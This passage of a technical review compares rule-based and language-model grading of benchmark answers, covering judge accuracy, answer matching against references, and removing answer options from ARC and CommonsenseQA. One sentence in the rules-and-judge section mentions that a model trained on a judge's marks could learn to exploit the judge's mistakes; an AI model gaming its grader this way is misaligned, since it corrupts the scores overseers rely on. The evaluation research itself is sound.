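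| GPT-4o | General-purpose model | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| xVerify 0.5B | Trained verifier | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| xVerify 7B | Trained verifier | 97.8% | 96.4% |

The best judges do much better than the rules but differ little from one another. On maths, xVerify 7B beats GPT-4o by about 15 responses out of 2,331. Not every judge beats the rules, though. JudgeLM, which gives scores from 1 to 10 and wasn't designed for yes-or-no decisions, did worse than OpenCompass's rules on both kinds of question. CompassJudger handled multiple choice well but was no better than OpenCompass at recognising equivalent formulas.

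The test also makes rules look worse than they would on an ordinary run of ARC. After the human labelling, Chen and colleagues added altered versions of some items to make the collection harder. In 844 of the 1,663 multiple-choice items, they changed the options, for example by adding and removing wrong options or by replacing the letters with Roman numerals, which a pattern that looks for A to D can't find. For maths, they had GPT-4o rewrite some answers in equivalent forms, such as 2,700 as "two thousand seven hundred". These are fair tests of robustness, but GSM8K and ARC as published contain neither Roman numerals nor reference answers in words. xVerify had another advantage over the rules because its training data included the same kinds of alteration.

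It is unclear how much of this applies to the three benchmarks. CommonsenseQA isn't in the data. GSM8K contributes 262 of the 2,331 maths items in the main test, and olympiad problems contribute about three times as many. Chen and colleagues don't report GSM8K separately, so GPT-4o's roughly 98 errors on the maths items could in principle include many or none of the GSM8K responses.

The evidence for ARC is better. The second collection, which draws on question sets absent from training, classes ARC answers as short written answers. It has 1,435 responses of that type, 807 of them to ARC questions. GPT-4o marked 97.5% of the 1,435 correctly, which leaves about 36 errors. Even if all of them were on ARC, GPT-4o would have marked at least 95.5% of the ARC responses correctly. LM Eval Harness scored 45.1% on the same type.

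Raw agreement makes the rules look better than they are on the maths in this second collection, because more than three quarters of the candidates' answers were wrong. UltraEval's rules matched the labels on 78.4% of responses, but their F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted, was 13.6%. GPT-4o reached 94.8% agreement and an F1 of 87.9%.

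Asking GPT-4o to reason before grading made little difference. Its score rose by about half a point on multiple choice in the main test and fell by half a point in the second collection, while the cost of the main test increased from $13.09 to $20.15. Matching a final answer to a reference is mostly a reading task, so extra reasoning helps little.

### Agreement of 99% and a catch rate of 30%

Two measurements from 2026 seem to conflict on how well rules work. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) found that rules and a judge almost always gave the same mark on mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used physics and astronomy olympiad problems, and its rules accepted fewer than a third of the answers that the full procedure accepted.

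| | *KCSAT-ML* | *StudyBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Answers compared | Whole numbers only | Nine types, including equations, intervals and phrases |
| Judge | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| What the judge marked | Every response | Only responses that the rules rejected |
| Size of the comparison | 70,431 responses | 6,720 responses |
| Result | Same mark on 99.31% | Rules accepted 739 of 2,492 accepted answers (29.65%) |

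Agreement between graders depends mostly on the type of answer. A whole number has essentially one written form once a program has removed commas and units, so two graders that find the same number will agree about it. A physics answer can take many forms, because a candidate may rearrange an equation, write an interval as an inequality, round a value differently or use another symbol for the same constant. *StudyBench* has separate rules for each answer type, but they still rejected many physics answers of this kind that the judge then accepted. The rules and the judge agreed almost perfectly on the study's multiple-choice and true-or-false answers.

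The two percentages also have different denominators. Park and colleagues had 95,072 responses to questions with whole-number answers, but their rules could extract a final answer from only 74.1% of them. The 99.31% excludes the rest, which probably include the messiest responses. In *StudyBench*, responses from which the rules couldn't extract an answer counted as rejections and went to the judge. If Park and colleagues had also counted these as rejections, their agreement would have been lower, by an amount that depends on how many the judge accepted.

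Their breakdown of the 483 disagreements between the rule-based program and the judge is the most useful result for GSM8K. In 44,982 responses the answer was unmistakable, because the candidate had put it in a box (a standard LaTeX command) or written nothing else. The program and the judge disagreed on 20 of these (0.04%). In the other 25,449 the program had to guess, taking a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line, and the two disagreed on 463 (1.8%). Typically the program had picked up an intermediate result from a long derivation while the judge had found the stated answer. The program had to guess more often when responses were written with reasoning switched on (46%) than without it (26%).

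In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the judge accepted an answer that the rules had rejected, and in the other 132 it rejected one that the rules had accepted. Park and colleagues nevertheless see no systematic tendency in the judge to accept or to reject. The imbalance probably has the same cause as it did with xFinder. When a program picks the wrong number out of a correct answer, it nearly always rejects the answer, because the wrong number seldom happens to equal the reference answer.

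Neither study had people check the marks. Park and colleagues treat the rules as the standard, then blame them for most of the disagreements. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence for it is a set of typical cases. In *StudyBench*, Chen and colleagues assume that the judge would have accepted everything the rules accepted and that its other acceptances were right. If the judge was too lenient, the rules recognized more than 30% of the answers that were actually correct. Some leniency is deliberate, since the judge's prompt allows a tolerance of about 2% on estimation problems and instructs the judge to ignore flaws in the derivation.

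For complex answers, some human evidence favours the judge. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and Math-Verify gave different marks, and compared both with human labels. The answers in this set, Principia VerifyBench, include matrices, equations and piecewise functions. o3 was right in 158 cases (94.05%) and Math-Verify in the other 10. Because the set contains only disagreements, the figure doesn't measure how often the two disagree or how often both accept a wrong answer. It also comes from graduate-level mathematics, where rule-based grading is weakest.

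### Rules first, judge second

On GSM8K, a judge adds almost nothing when the candidate states its number in a fixed place, because a program can read it. The same is true of an ARC answer that is just a letter. A judge corrects the score when candidates revise their answers, leave out the closing line, write numbers as words or give an option's text instead of its letter. Even a small correction can matter, since the 1.8% disagreement on responses where the program had to guess is larger than a half-point gap between two leading models.

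Many teams therefore combine rules with a judge model, as in *StudyBench*. The rules mark every response, and the judge marks only those the rules reject. This saves money, although cost is rarely an obstacle now (GPT-4o gave about 6,100 marks for $13.09, or about a fifth of a cent each). It also means that every clear match gets the same mark each time.

However, this arrangement biases scores upward, because a judge that checks only rejected answers can raise a score but never lower it. Each wrong answer it accepts inflates the score, so the size of the bias depends on how many wrong answers there are. Suppose the rules recognise about 95% of right answers and accept no wrong ones, and the judge recovers all the right answers they missed but also accepts 10% of the wrong ones.

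| Out of 1,000 responses | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Score from the rules alone | 90.0% | 47.4% |
| Right answers the judge recovers | 50 | 26 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 5 | 50 |
| Score from rules and judge | 95.5% | 55.0% |

The judge makes the strong candidate's score more accurate and the weak one's less accurate. In general, it helps only if it recovers more right answers than it lets through wrong ones. A judge that sees the reference answer should accept far fewer than 10% of wrong whole numbers, so the risk on GSM8K is modest. The risk is greater for written answers, which leave more room for lenient grading. *StudyBench* also keeps its judge out of training and bases rewards only on the rules, because a model rewarded on the judge's marks could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

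Nobody rechecks answers that the rules accept, so any mistakes there go uncorrected. A rule that takes the last number in a response will sometimes accept a wrong answer because that number happens to match the correct one. It is safer to let the program accept only boxed answers, bare answers and exact closing lines, and to send every other response to the judge, including those in which the program found no answer.

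A team with a few hours for human marking will learn most from the responses on which the rules and the judge disagree. In *KCSAT-ML*, they disagreed on 483 of more than 70,000 responses, and two people could read those 483 in a day or two. Finding the disagreements requires running the judge on every response, including those the rules accept. The team should also mark a small random sample of the answers that both graders accepted, since both can misread a response in the same way.

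## Comparing an answer with the reference answer

Once a grader has found the candidate's final answer, it has to decide whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. This is trivial when both are "100", but matching "table salt" with "sodium chloride" requires a little chemistry, and matching "the falls" with "waterfall" requires ordinary English. When a question has only one right answer, recent language models, including some small enough to run on a laptop, do this about as consistently as people, while the models of 2024 were noticeably worse.

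### Why matching is usually easier

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines two functions, one for matching and one for judging without a reference. Q is the question, r is the response, a is the reference answer and A<sub>Q</sub> is the set of all correct answers.

M(Q, r, a) = 1 if r means the same as a in the context of Q, and 0 otherwise

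V(Q, r) = 1 if r belongs to A<sub>Q</sub>, and 0 otherwise

Matching an answer to a reference usually requires only recognising a paraphrase or converting a unit, while verifying an answer without a reference can be nearly as hard as answering the question. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects with up to ten options). Models were about as accurate at judging whether a single option was right as at answering the question outright, and smaller models were worse at this judgement. A judge without a reference is therefore likely to be weakest on hard questions, where the models being graded make most of their mistakes.

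Matching loses its advantage when a question has many distinct correct answers. Suppose a question asks for a prime number between 100 and 200, the reference answer is 101, and a candidate answers 149. A judge with no reference could confirm that 149 is correct with a few divisions, but a judge that only compares it with the reference would reject it unless the answer key listed all 21 primes in the range. Chandak and colleagues give an example from graph theory, where the task is to draw a network with a set distance between two points. A program can measure that distance quickly, but matching would require a list of every qualifying network and a way to recognise the same network drawn differently. GSM8K avoids this problem because each solution ends in one number, but some ARC and CommonsenseQA questions have several reasonable answers when the options are removed.

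### Trivia answers in 2024

In 2024 Thakur and colleagues tested matching under easy conditions, using short factual answers on which people rarely disagree. Nine language models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered the same 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA. Eleven language models and two simple string rules graded the answers. One of the rules accepted any response that contained a reference answer. Human graders agreed with the majority vote 98.5% of the time (a Scott's pi of 0.96), so the team used one human grader per answer for the rest of the study.

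The best judges were Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, with a pi of 0.88, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 0.87. Given the study's mix of right and wrong answers, a pi of 0.88 corresponds to roughly 95% agreement. The best judges therefore disagreed with the human mark about three times as often as a human grader disagreed with the majority. Even these judges gave some candidates scores up to 5 points away from the human score, and some judges with more than 90% agreement were over 10 points off.

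Thakur and colleagues also estimated how lenient each judge was. In their model, a judge gives the right mark with probability P<sub>c</sub>. Otherwise it guesses, choosing "correct" with probability P<sub>+</sub>. A wrong answer is therefore marked correct with probability (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × P<sub>+</sub>, and a right answer is marked wrong with probability (1 − P<sub>c</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>+</sub>). The last two columns below come from applying these formulas to the published estimates.

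| Judge | Scott's pi | P<sub>c</sub> | P<sub>+</sub> | Implied false acceptance rate | Implied false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Most of the judges were lenient. Llama 2 70B and JudgeLM have a similar pi, but Llama accepted a third of the wrong answers, while JudgeLM rejected a quarter of the right ones.

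The best judges erred mostly on incomplete answers. Annotators sorted the mistakes in 900 answers from one of the weaker candidates by type, and the team checked how many of each type GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had caught. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama rejected 96.6%. They rejected only 33.9% and 23.3% of the answers that gave just part of what the question asked for. For example, the annotators marked "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as an incomplete answer to a question asking for five Tudor monarchs, because three of the names lack their numerals. Many people would accept that answer, so the judges may seem lenient partly because the annotators were strict.

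Several judges sometimes rejected a response that copied the reference answer word for word, and some accepted a bare "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a quiz question. Llama 2 70B did this often, although its agreement on ordinary answers was fairly high. Thakur and colleagues suspect that such judges mistakenly grade the reference answer instead of the response.

The team tried four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the longest of which included detailed guidelines and examples. More detailed prompts slightly improved the three best judges, but most of the others agreed with people less.

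Poor judges could still put the candidates in nearly the same order as humans did. The rule that checked whether the response contained the reference answer had a pi of 0.64, but its ranking of the nine candidates had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Mistral 7B, with a pi of 0.66, reached 0.98. These judges' errors affected all the candidates in much the same way, and the candidates differed widely in ability. Neither condition holds for a group of strong models within a point or two of one another.

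### The same judge with and without a reference

A year later Chandak and colleagues found much higher agreement, and they tested the same model with and without the reference answer. They started with the hardest level of MATH, where the Math-Verify program can compare most final answers with the key. They used the program's marks as ground truth, so these figures measure agreement with the program, not with people. Qwen2.5 7B, the model whose answers were graded, got about half the problems right.

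| Method | Scott's pi with the program's marks |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference by DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Candidate says "true" or "false" to each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

If half the answers are right, a pi of 0.97 means about 98.5% agreement and a pi of 0.72 means about 86%. Giving DeepSeek V3 the reference answer therefore cut its disagreements from about 14% of answers to about 1.5%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters also graded better with the reference than a model about 400 times its size did without it.

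In the last two rows of the table, the candidate answers in a different format, so these rows show whether it succeeds on the same problems as when it answers freely. When it judged each option "true" or "false", it scored about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but a pi of 0.43 means that it often passed different problems despite the similar total.

The program can grade MATH answers, so a language model isn't really needed there. To test answers in words, the team removed the answer options from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek V3 rated how well each of 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would work without its options, and about 5,500 scored at least 8 out of 10. The team drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each of four candidates (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B). All four candidates answered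 every GPQA-Diamond question.

Two members of the team independently compared the answers with the reference answers, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro answer and about five minutes on each GPQA question with its four answers. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without answer options and whether it had only one right answer. The team analyzed only the questions that both members rated highly on both points, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

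On both sets, small Qwen3 models that matched answers against the reference agreed with the two people nearly as well as the two agreed with each other, and the larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human agreement. Judges without a reference did clearly worse. More than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made without one were wrong answers marked as correct, so they overstated the candidates' scores. Chandak and colleagues think that such judges often accept answers that only look right.

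The comparison somewhat favours matching, because both the people and the program treated the reference answer as correct, so errors in it counted against judges that worked without it. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because on MATH about one reference answer in seven would have to be wrong to account for DeepSeek V3's disagreements.

The choice of matcher had little effect on how the candidates ranked. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models using DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 4B as matchers and found no statistically significant changes, although a few neighbouring models swapped places. GPQA-Diamond is small, so only large shifts would have reached significance there. They still advise everyone who uses a benchmark to use the same matcher, which would remove those small differences. Answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because candidates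 wrote shorter responses when they had no options to work through.

A smaller check with another model gave similar results. For *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions with images, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each extracted final answer with the reference answer. The check covered 600 answers from six candidates, and the model's agreement with people on each candidate's answers ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Agreement was generally lower for candidates whose answers the human graders also disagreed about, which suggests that unclear answers caused part of the shortfall.

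### Removing the criteria, then the answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested whether a judge needs scoring criteria or a reference answer, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams in subjects from mathematics to Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations then marked each set, a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers three times, giving 3,456 marks in total.

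The judges graded the two test sheets almost perfectly. The blank sheet scored zero all 432 times, and the official answers earned at least 90% of full marks in 285 of 288 gradings. In the three exceptions, a judge gave zero to an answer that it gave full marks the other two times. Thakur and colleagues saw judges reject word-for-word reference answers in 2024. This fault still occurs, but in this test it affected only about one grading in a hundred.

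Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences in how generous the judges were overall explained only 0.2%. Disagreements about particular answers make up most of the remaining 4.3%. The 95.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions, so part of it could come from judges agreeing that answers to hard questions deserve fewer marks, even if they can't tell two answers to the same question apart.

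Raising each judge model's reasoning effort from low to high changed its average mark by less than half a percentage point, although it made repeat marks more consistent. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tested in six configurations in total, gave much the same marks as the cheaper judges.

Lin then removed the guidance from 12 of the questions in two steps.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the candidate's answer | Reliability (ICC) |
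|---|---|
| Scoring criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well raised average scores by 7.4% of full marks, though judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the marks they had given with full guidance. The effect depended on whether the judge could work out the answer for itself. The judges separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on the one mathematics question Lin examined for this, but on questions that only the official answer could settle, the spread of marks fell to about a third of its previous size.

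These results rest on only 12 questions. Three were essays for which the exam board publishes no official answer, so removing it can have affected at most nine. No person marked the answers, so Lin's figures show that the judges agreed with one another and handled the two test sheets correctly, but not that a human examiner would have given the same marks. Still, the finding that judges need the reference answer more than the criteria fits the results of Chandak and colleagues, who had much more evidence.

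### How large the judge has to be

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested far more judges and compared all of them with people. Three trained annotators marked each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The questions came from six sets, ranging from general reading comprehension to questions about corporate documents. Each of 54 language models then marked the same answers. The average kappa between two human annotators was 0.801, and each judge's kappa is its average kappa with the three annotators.

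By this measure, 27 of the 54 judges were within or above the normal range of human agreement. Within a model family, agreement rose steeply with size up to about 30 billion parameters, but little after that.

| Kappa with human annotators | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–12 billion | 27–32 billion | 70–72 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.005 (1B), 0.626 (3B) | 0.730 | – | 0.798 | 0.790 |
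| Gemma 3 | 0.560 | 0.686 | 0.812 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 | – | 0.532 | 0.753 | 0.785 | – |

Across model families, size was a poor predictor of how well a judge agreed with people. Qwen3 4B scored 0.749, higher than GPT-4o (0.728) and GPT-5-chat (0.720). Han and colleagues conclude that training matters more than the number of parameters. This is reasonable for medium and large models, but their smallest judges were among the worst, and the Llama model with 1 billion parameters agreed with people no more than expected by chance.

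GPT-5-chat may have disagreed with the annotators because it was stricter about partial credit, not because it can't match short answers. Much of this task is deciding when an incomplete answer deserves half a mark, so a stricter judge would disagree on many answers without misreading any of them. Kappa doesn't measure whose standard was better. Four judges agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another, but this is also little evidence of better grading, since a grader that always sided with the most common opinion would do the same.

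*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) also found that small models marked as consistently as large ones. It compared models with pairs of examiners who had marked the same answers for the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. In mathematics, the two examiners' agreement was about 0.84, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed with them slightly more closely than they did with each other.

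A judge seems to need enough ability to read the question and recognise an equivalent answer, but to benefit little from more. The number of parameters required depends on the task and the model's age. Qwen3 1.7B was an adequate judge of mathematical expressions in 2025, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had struggled to judge trivia answers a year earlier. Lin's cheapest judges are small only compared with their makers' largest models, so that study doesn't show how small a judge can be.

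### Which results apply to GSM8K, ARC and CommonsenseQA

The MATH results should carry over to GSM8K, because comparing two whole numbers is easier than comparing two algebraic expressions. A recent model with a few billion parameters is probably enough for this comparison. The MATH results don't cover finding the answer in a long response, though. For candidates that reason at length, Chandak and colleagues gave the matcher only the text inside answer tags, and *KMMMU* also extracted the final answer before comparing it.

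Their prompt should also be changed to require the exact number for GSM8K. It has the matcher accept any number within 1% of the reference answer, which makes sense for a physics calculation with rounding. But on a GSM8K problem with the answer 400, a candidate that wrote 402 would pass despite an arithmetic mistake.

We should not expect even an equally accurate matcher to reach a pi of 0.97 on GSM8K, because pi also depends on the share of answers that are right. If a matcher marks 1.5% of right answers wrong and 1.5% of wrong answers right, its pi is 0.97 when half the answers are right and 0.86 when 95% are.

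ARC is close to the material in these studies. Its answers are mostly words or short phrases about science, and the questions kept after filtering MMLU-Pro were mostly about science and engineering. GPT-4o's 97.5% agreement in the xVerify test, on short answers that came mostly from ARC, also supports the comparison. Vague answers are the main risk. If the reference answer to the mineral question is "luster", a candidate might write "how it looks", and the judges tested in 2024 accepted most incomplete answers of that kind. Chandak and colleagues required a response to contain everything in the reference answer but allowed it to be more specific, so "metallic luster" passes and "how it looks" probably fails. Thakur and colleagues found the best judges hard to steer with instructions, so a team that adds such a rule should check on a few dozen vague answers that the judge follows it.

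The evidence that a judge can reliably compare an answer with the reference is weakest for CommonsenseQA. Comparing a candidate's answer with a reference answer such as "waterfall" is as easy as any ARC comparison, so a judge would probably agree with a person. But Chandak and colleagues' comparison with human graders covers only questions with a single right answer, and their filtering removed many psychology, law and history questions. Many CommonsenseQA questions would probably fail the same filter. CommonsenseQA questions also resemble those in Lin's study that could be settled only by consulting the official answer, so a judge is likely to need the reference answer more on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K, where it can redo the calculation.

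None of the answers behind these agreement figures were written to mislead the grader. The prompt from Chandak and colleagues lets a response include additional possible answers, so "a bridge or a waterfall" might pass on the river question. A team that wants a single answer should tell the judge to reject responses that offer alternatives.

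## Grading ARC and CommonsenseQA without the answer options

Answer matching works well when a question has one right answer, but many ARC and CommonsenseQA questions have several without the options. A candidate can then give a sensible answer that doesn't match the key, and a judge that compares the two accurately will mark the answer wrong. Researchers remove the options anyway because options let candidates score by guessing and because models tend to pick certain letters.

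### Sensible answers that differ from the key

One CommonsenseQA question asks what sort of place uses a revolving door as a security measure as well as for two-way traffic. The options are bank, library, department store, mall and New York. Most people would pick bank from that list, but "an office building" is just as good an answer when the options aren't shown, since many office lobbies use revolving doors to control who comes in. The table shows how four invented answers would fare if the reference answer is "bank".

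| Candidate's answer | Judge comparing it with "bank" | Person asked whether it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| "A bank" | Correct | Yes |
| "An office building" | Probably incorrect | Yes |
| "Banks, airports and office buildings" | Probably correct | Yes |
| "A swimming pool" | Incorrect | No |

The third answer probably passes because many judge prompts, including the one Myrzakhan and colleagues used, allow a response to say more than the reference answer. A candidate that lists several places therefore scores better than one that names only one good place, although the longer answer may not reflect any more knowledge of doors.

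ARC has the same problem. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* cites a question that asks what many animals depend on plants for. The key is shelter, and the other options were pollination, seed dispersal and sunlight. "Food" is at least as good an answer, but the original question was fair because food wasn't an option. Another question asks what water freezing is an example of. The key is a liquid changing to a solid, but "phase transition" is also right.

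Even among the options listed in CommonsenseQA, the key often has a close competitor. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, had people rate each option for 125 questions on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option without seeing the question's other options. In 28 questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the key. One of these questions asks what friends might do plenty of when they get together to watch a film. The options include enjoying stories, passing time and having fun, all of which fit.

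Some of those 28 cases are probably noise, because each option had only five ratings. When Palta and colleagues showed people all five options together, the majority choice matched the answer key on more than 87% of questions. People seem to use the other options to work out which answer the question writer had in mind, which they can't do in an open-answer version.

GPT-4's errors were concentrated in the same questions. The published percentages imply that, when shown the options, it disagreed with the answer key on 18 of the 115 scored questions, and that 11 of those 18 were among the 27 flagged questions. So even in the multiple-choice version, many of a strong model's "errors" on CommonsenseQA are on questions where people also find another answer more plausible.

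In *Differentiable Open-Ended Commonsense Reasoning*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) reworded 683 ARC test questions to work without options and asked crowd workers for more answers, which gave an average of 6.8 accepted answers per question. A key with one answer per question would miss most of these. The average for ARC as a whole may be different, because they picked questions that suit open answers.

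### Choosing which questions to convert

*Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) introduced ARC-DA, an open-answer set drawn from ARC, and relied mostly on people to choose its questions. A filter first removed every question containing any of a list of phrases, including "which of", "most" and "best", which eliminated about half of ARC. Five crowd workers then answered each remaining question without its options. A question stayed in if at least two workers answered it and at least two of the answers shared a meaningful word. Finally, staff reviewers removed questions that were still too open (such as "Name an insect"), corrected the list of accepted answers and reworded clumsy questions. Of the original 7,787 questions, 2,985 remained, with 8,436 accepted answers in total.

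In June 2024 Myrzakhan and colleagues used GPT-4 for the same job on eight of their nine question sets. They kept all of the ninth, WinoGrande, because it consists of fill-in-the-blank sentences. In the first stage, GPT-4 labeled each question "yes" or "no" for whether it could be answered without its options. The team read 100 questions with each label and found that about 5% of the "yes" questions were unsuitable, while about 40% of the "no" questions were suitable, often ones containing "Which of". In the second stage, GPT-4 therefore rated each "no" question from 1 to 10 for how confidently someone could answer it without the options, and the team discarded those that scored below 5.

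| | Questions considered | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by people and a phrase list (2021) | 7,787 | 2,985 | 38% |
| ARC, by GPT-4 (2024) | 3,428 | 3,118 | 91% |
| CommonsenseQA, by GPT-4 (2024) | 1,221 | 710 | 58% |

Part of the gap between 38% and 91% comes from the phrase list, which is crude and discards good questions. But the GPT-4 filter also had a gap of its own. Both of its prompts ask whether a question can be answered without the options, and neither asks whether it has only one right answer. The question about animals and plants is perfectly answerable, so it could pass easily. (Chandak and colleagues, a year later, had people check both points.)

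The results on HellaSwag, another of the nine sets, support this criticism. Its questions ask for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. The filter kept 3,915 of them, and GPT-4's score fell from 91% with options to 24% without. Myrzakhan and colleagues concluded that too many continuations were valid and left HellaSwag off their leaderboard. They kept CommonsenseQA, which has a milder form of the same problem.

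### GPT-4 as the judge

The same version of GPT-4 that filtered the questions also graded the answers. Myrzakhan and colleagues put the rule against conflicting statements in the grading prompt so that a response wouldn't pass just because it mentioned a word from the answer key.

The prompt is unclear about whether to accept "an office building". The instruction to grade only on factual accuracy favours accepting a sensible answer, but the prompt also gives "bank" as the true answer, which is a reason to reject anything else. A judge could reasonably do either, and might not be consistent.

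In the team's own check of 100 marks, Cohen's kappa was 0.83. The reported error rate was below 5%, and the two figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same 100 answers. The rate of disagreement follows from kappa and the chance agreement P<sub>e</sub>:

disagreement = (1 − κ) × (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

The five main candidates got about 57% of the open questions right on average. With that mix, P<sub>e</sub> is 0.51 and a kappa of 0.83 means about eight disagreements in 100. There would be only four if about 86% of the answers had the same mark. The sample may have been lopsided, because it covered all the models in the study and the small ones got most questions wrong.

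The check provides very little evidence of how accurately GPT-4 grades ARC or CommonsenseQA alone, since a random sample of 100 answers would contain about 13 from ARC and three from CommonsenseQA. Even if GPT-4 graded all of those correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 25% on ARC and 71% on CommonsenseQA.

### Why the scores fell

Every candidate scored much lower without the options. Both versions of each test below use the same filtered questions.

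| Candidate | ARC with options | ARC without | CommonsenseQA with options | CommonsenseQA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.54% | 82.68% | 84.93% | 62.96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.64% | 78.42% | 79.15% | 67.89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 97.50% | 75.47% | 86.76% | 63.66% |
| Gemini Pro | 90.96% | 72.35% | 66.62% | 50.56% |
| Mistral Large | 89.96% | 72.32% | 69.58% | 55.35% |

Both models are long out of date. GPT-3.5, the older and generally weaker one, beat GPT-4 on CommonsenseQA when the answer options were removed. It got 482 of the 710 questions right and GPT-4 got 447, although GPT-4 had been 41 questions ahead with the options. Whether sampling noise could explain the 35-question gap is borderline if the two models' errors are unrelated, but the gap is probably too large to be noise if they tend to miss the same questions.

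Myrzakhan and colleagues link the fall to guessing. If a candidate knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score with k options is

s = p + (1 − p) / k

For GPT-4 this gives a p of 94.1% on ARC (with four options) and 81.2% on CommonsenseQA (with five). Blind guessing would have added only 1.5 points on ARC and 3.8 on CommonsenseQA, but GPT-4's scores fell by 12.9 and 22.0. By the formula, weaker models should also lose more, since they guess more often, but on CommonsenseQA the two models with the best multiple-choice scores, Claude and GPT-4, lost the most. A preference for certain letters doesn't explain the falls either, since it would mostly make candidates miss questions they could answer.

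The candidates may really be worse at producing an answer than at recognising one. When options are given, a candidate with only partial knowledge can rule out three poor answers and keep the fourth. The human grading of ARC-DA gives a rough idea of how much this matters. One of its creators graded answers to 338 open questions, with partial credit, and the best model scored 85.9%. The comparable score on the multiple-choice originals was 92.6%, about 7 points higher, whereas the 2024 candidates lost between 12 and 22 points on ARC without the options. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that scores fall less when the grader can recognise unlisted right answers.

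Non-unique answers probably account for some of the rest. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), a study of questions about images, suggests the same. It compared scores with and without options, using Qwen2.5 32B to match the open answers to a reference. Without options, five of the models lost between 34 and 57 points on A-OKVQA, which needs everyday knowledge. The same five changed by between −12 and +8 points on V*Bench, which asks about small visual details. On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the five with options and the worst without them. The five scores were spread over 20 points with options, but without them they were all close to a third and within about four points of one another. Because strong and weak models scored so similarly, the answer key is a more likely limit than their ability.

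But results from the same 2024 study suggest that the answer key doesn't explain the whole drop in scores. WinoGrande asks candidates to fill a blank in a sentence, usually with one of two names already in the sentence, which leaves little room for alternative right answers. Candidates still lost 16 points on average, about as much as on ARC and CommonsenseQA (each about 17). Something else in the open format, such as the wording of the prompt or the judge's marking, must have lowered their scores.

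Judge error can't explain the reversal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if the judge treated their answers alike. A judge that accepts a fixed share of wrong answers and rejects a fixed share of right ones narrows the gap between two models' scores but doesn't reverse their order, unless it does worse than chance. So either GPT-3.5 really gave more answers that matched the key, or the judge graded the two models' styles differently. GPT-4 might, for example, have named one specific place where GPT-3.5 listed several, but confirming this would require reading the answers.

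A judge's preference for its own company's models doesn't explain the reversal either, because OpenAI built both models involved. Such a preference could explain part of the ARC results, where the two OpenAI candidates lost 12 to 13 points and the other three lost 18 to 22. The question filter could also have contributed, since GPT-4 helped to choose the questions and may have kept those that suit it. The pattern disappears on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-4 lost more than Gemini or Mistral. Separating favouritism from real differences would require a second judge from another developer or, preferably, human grading.

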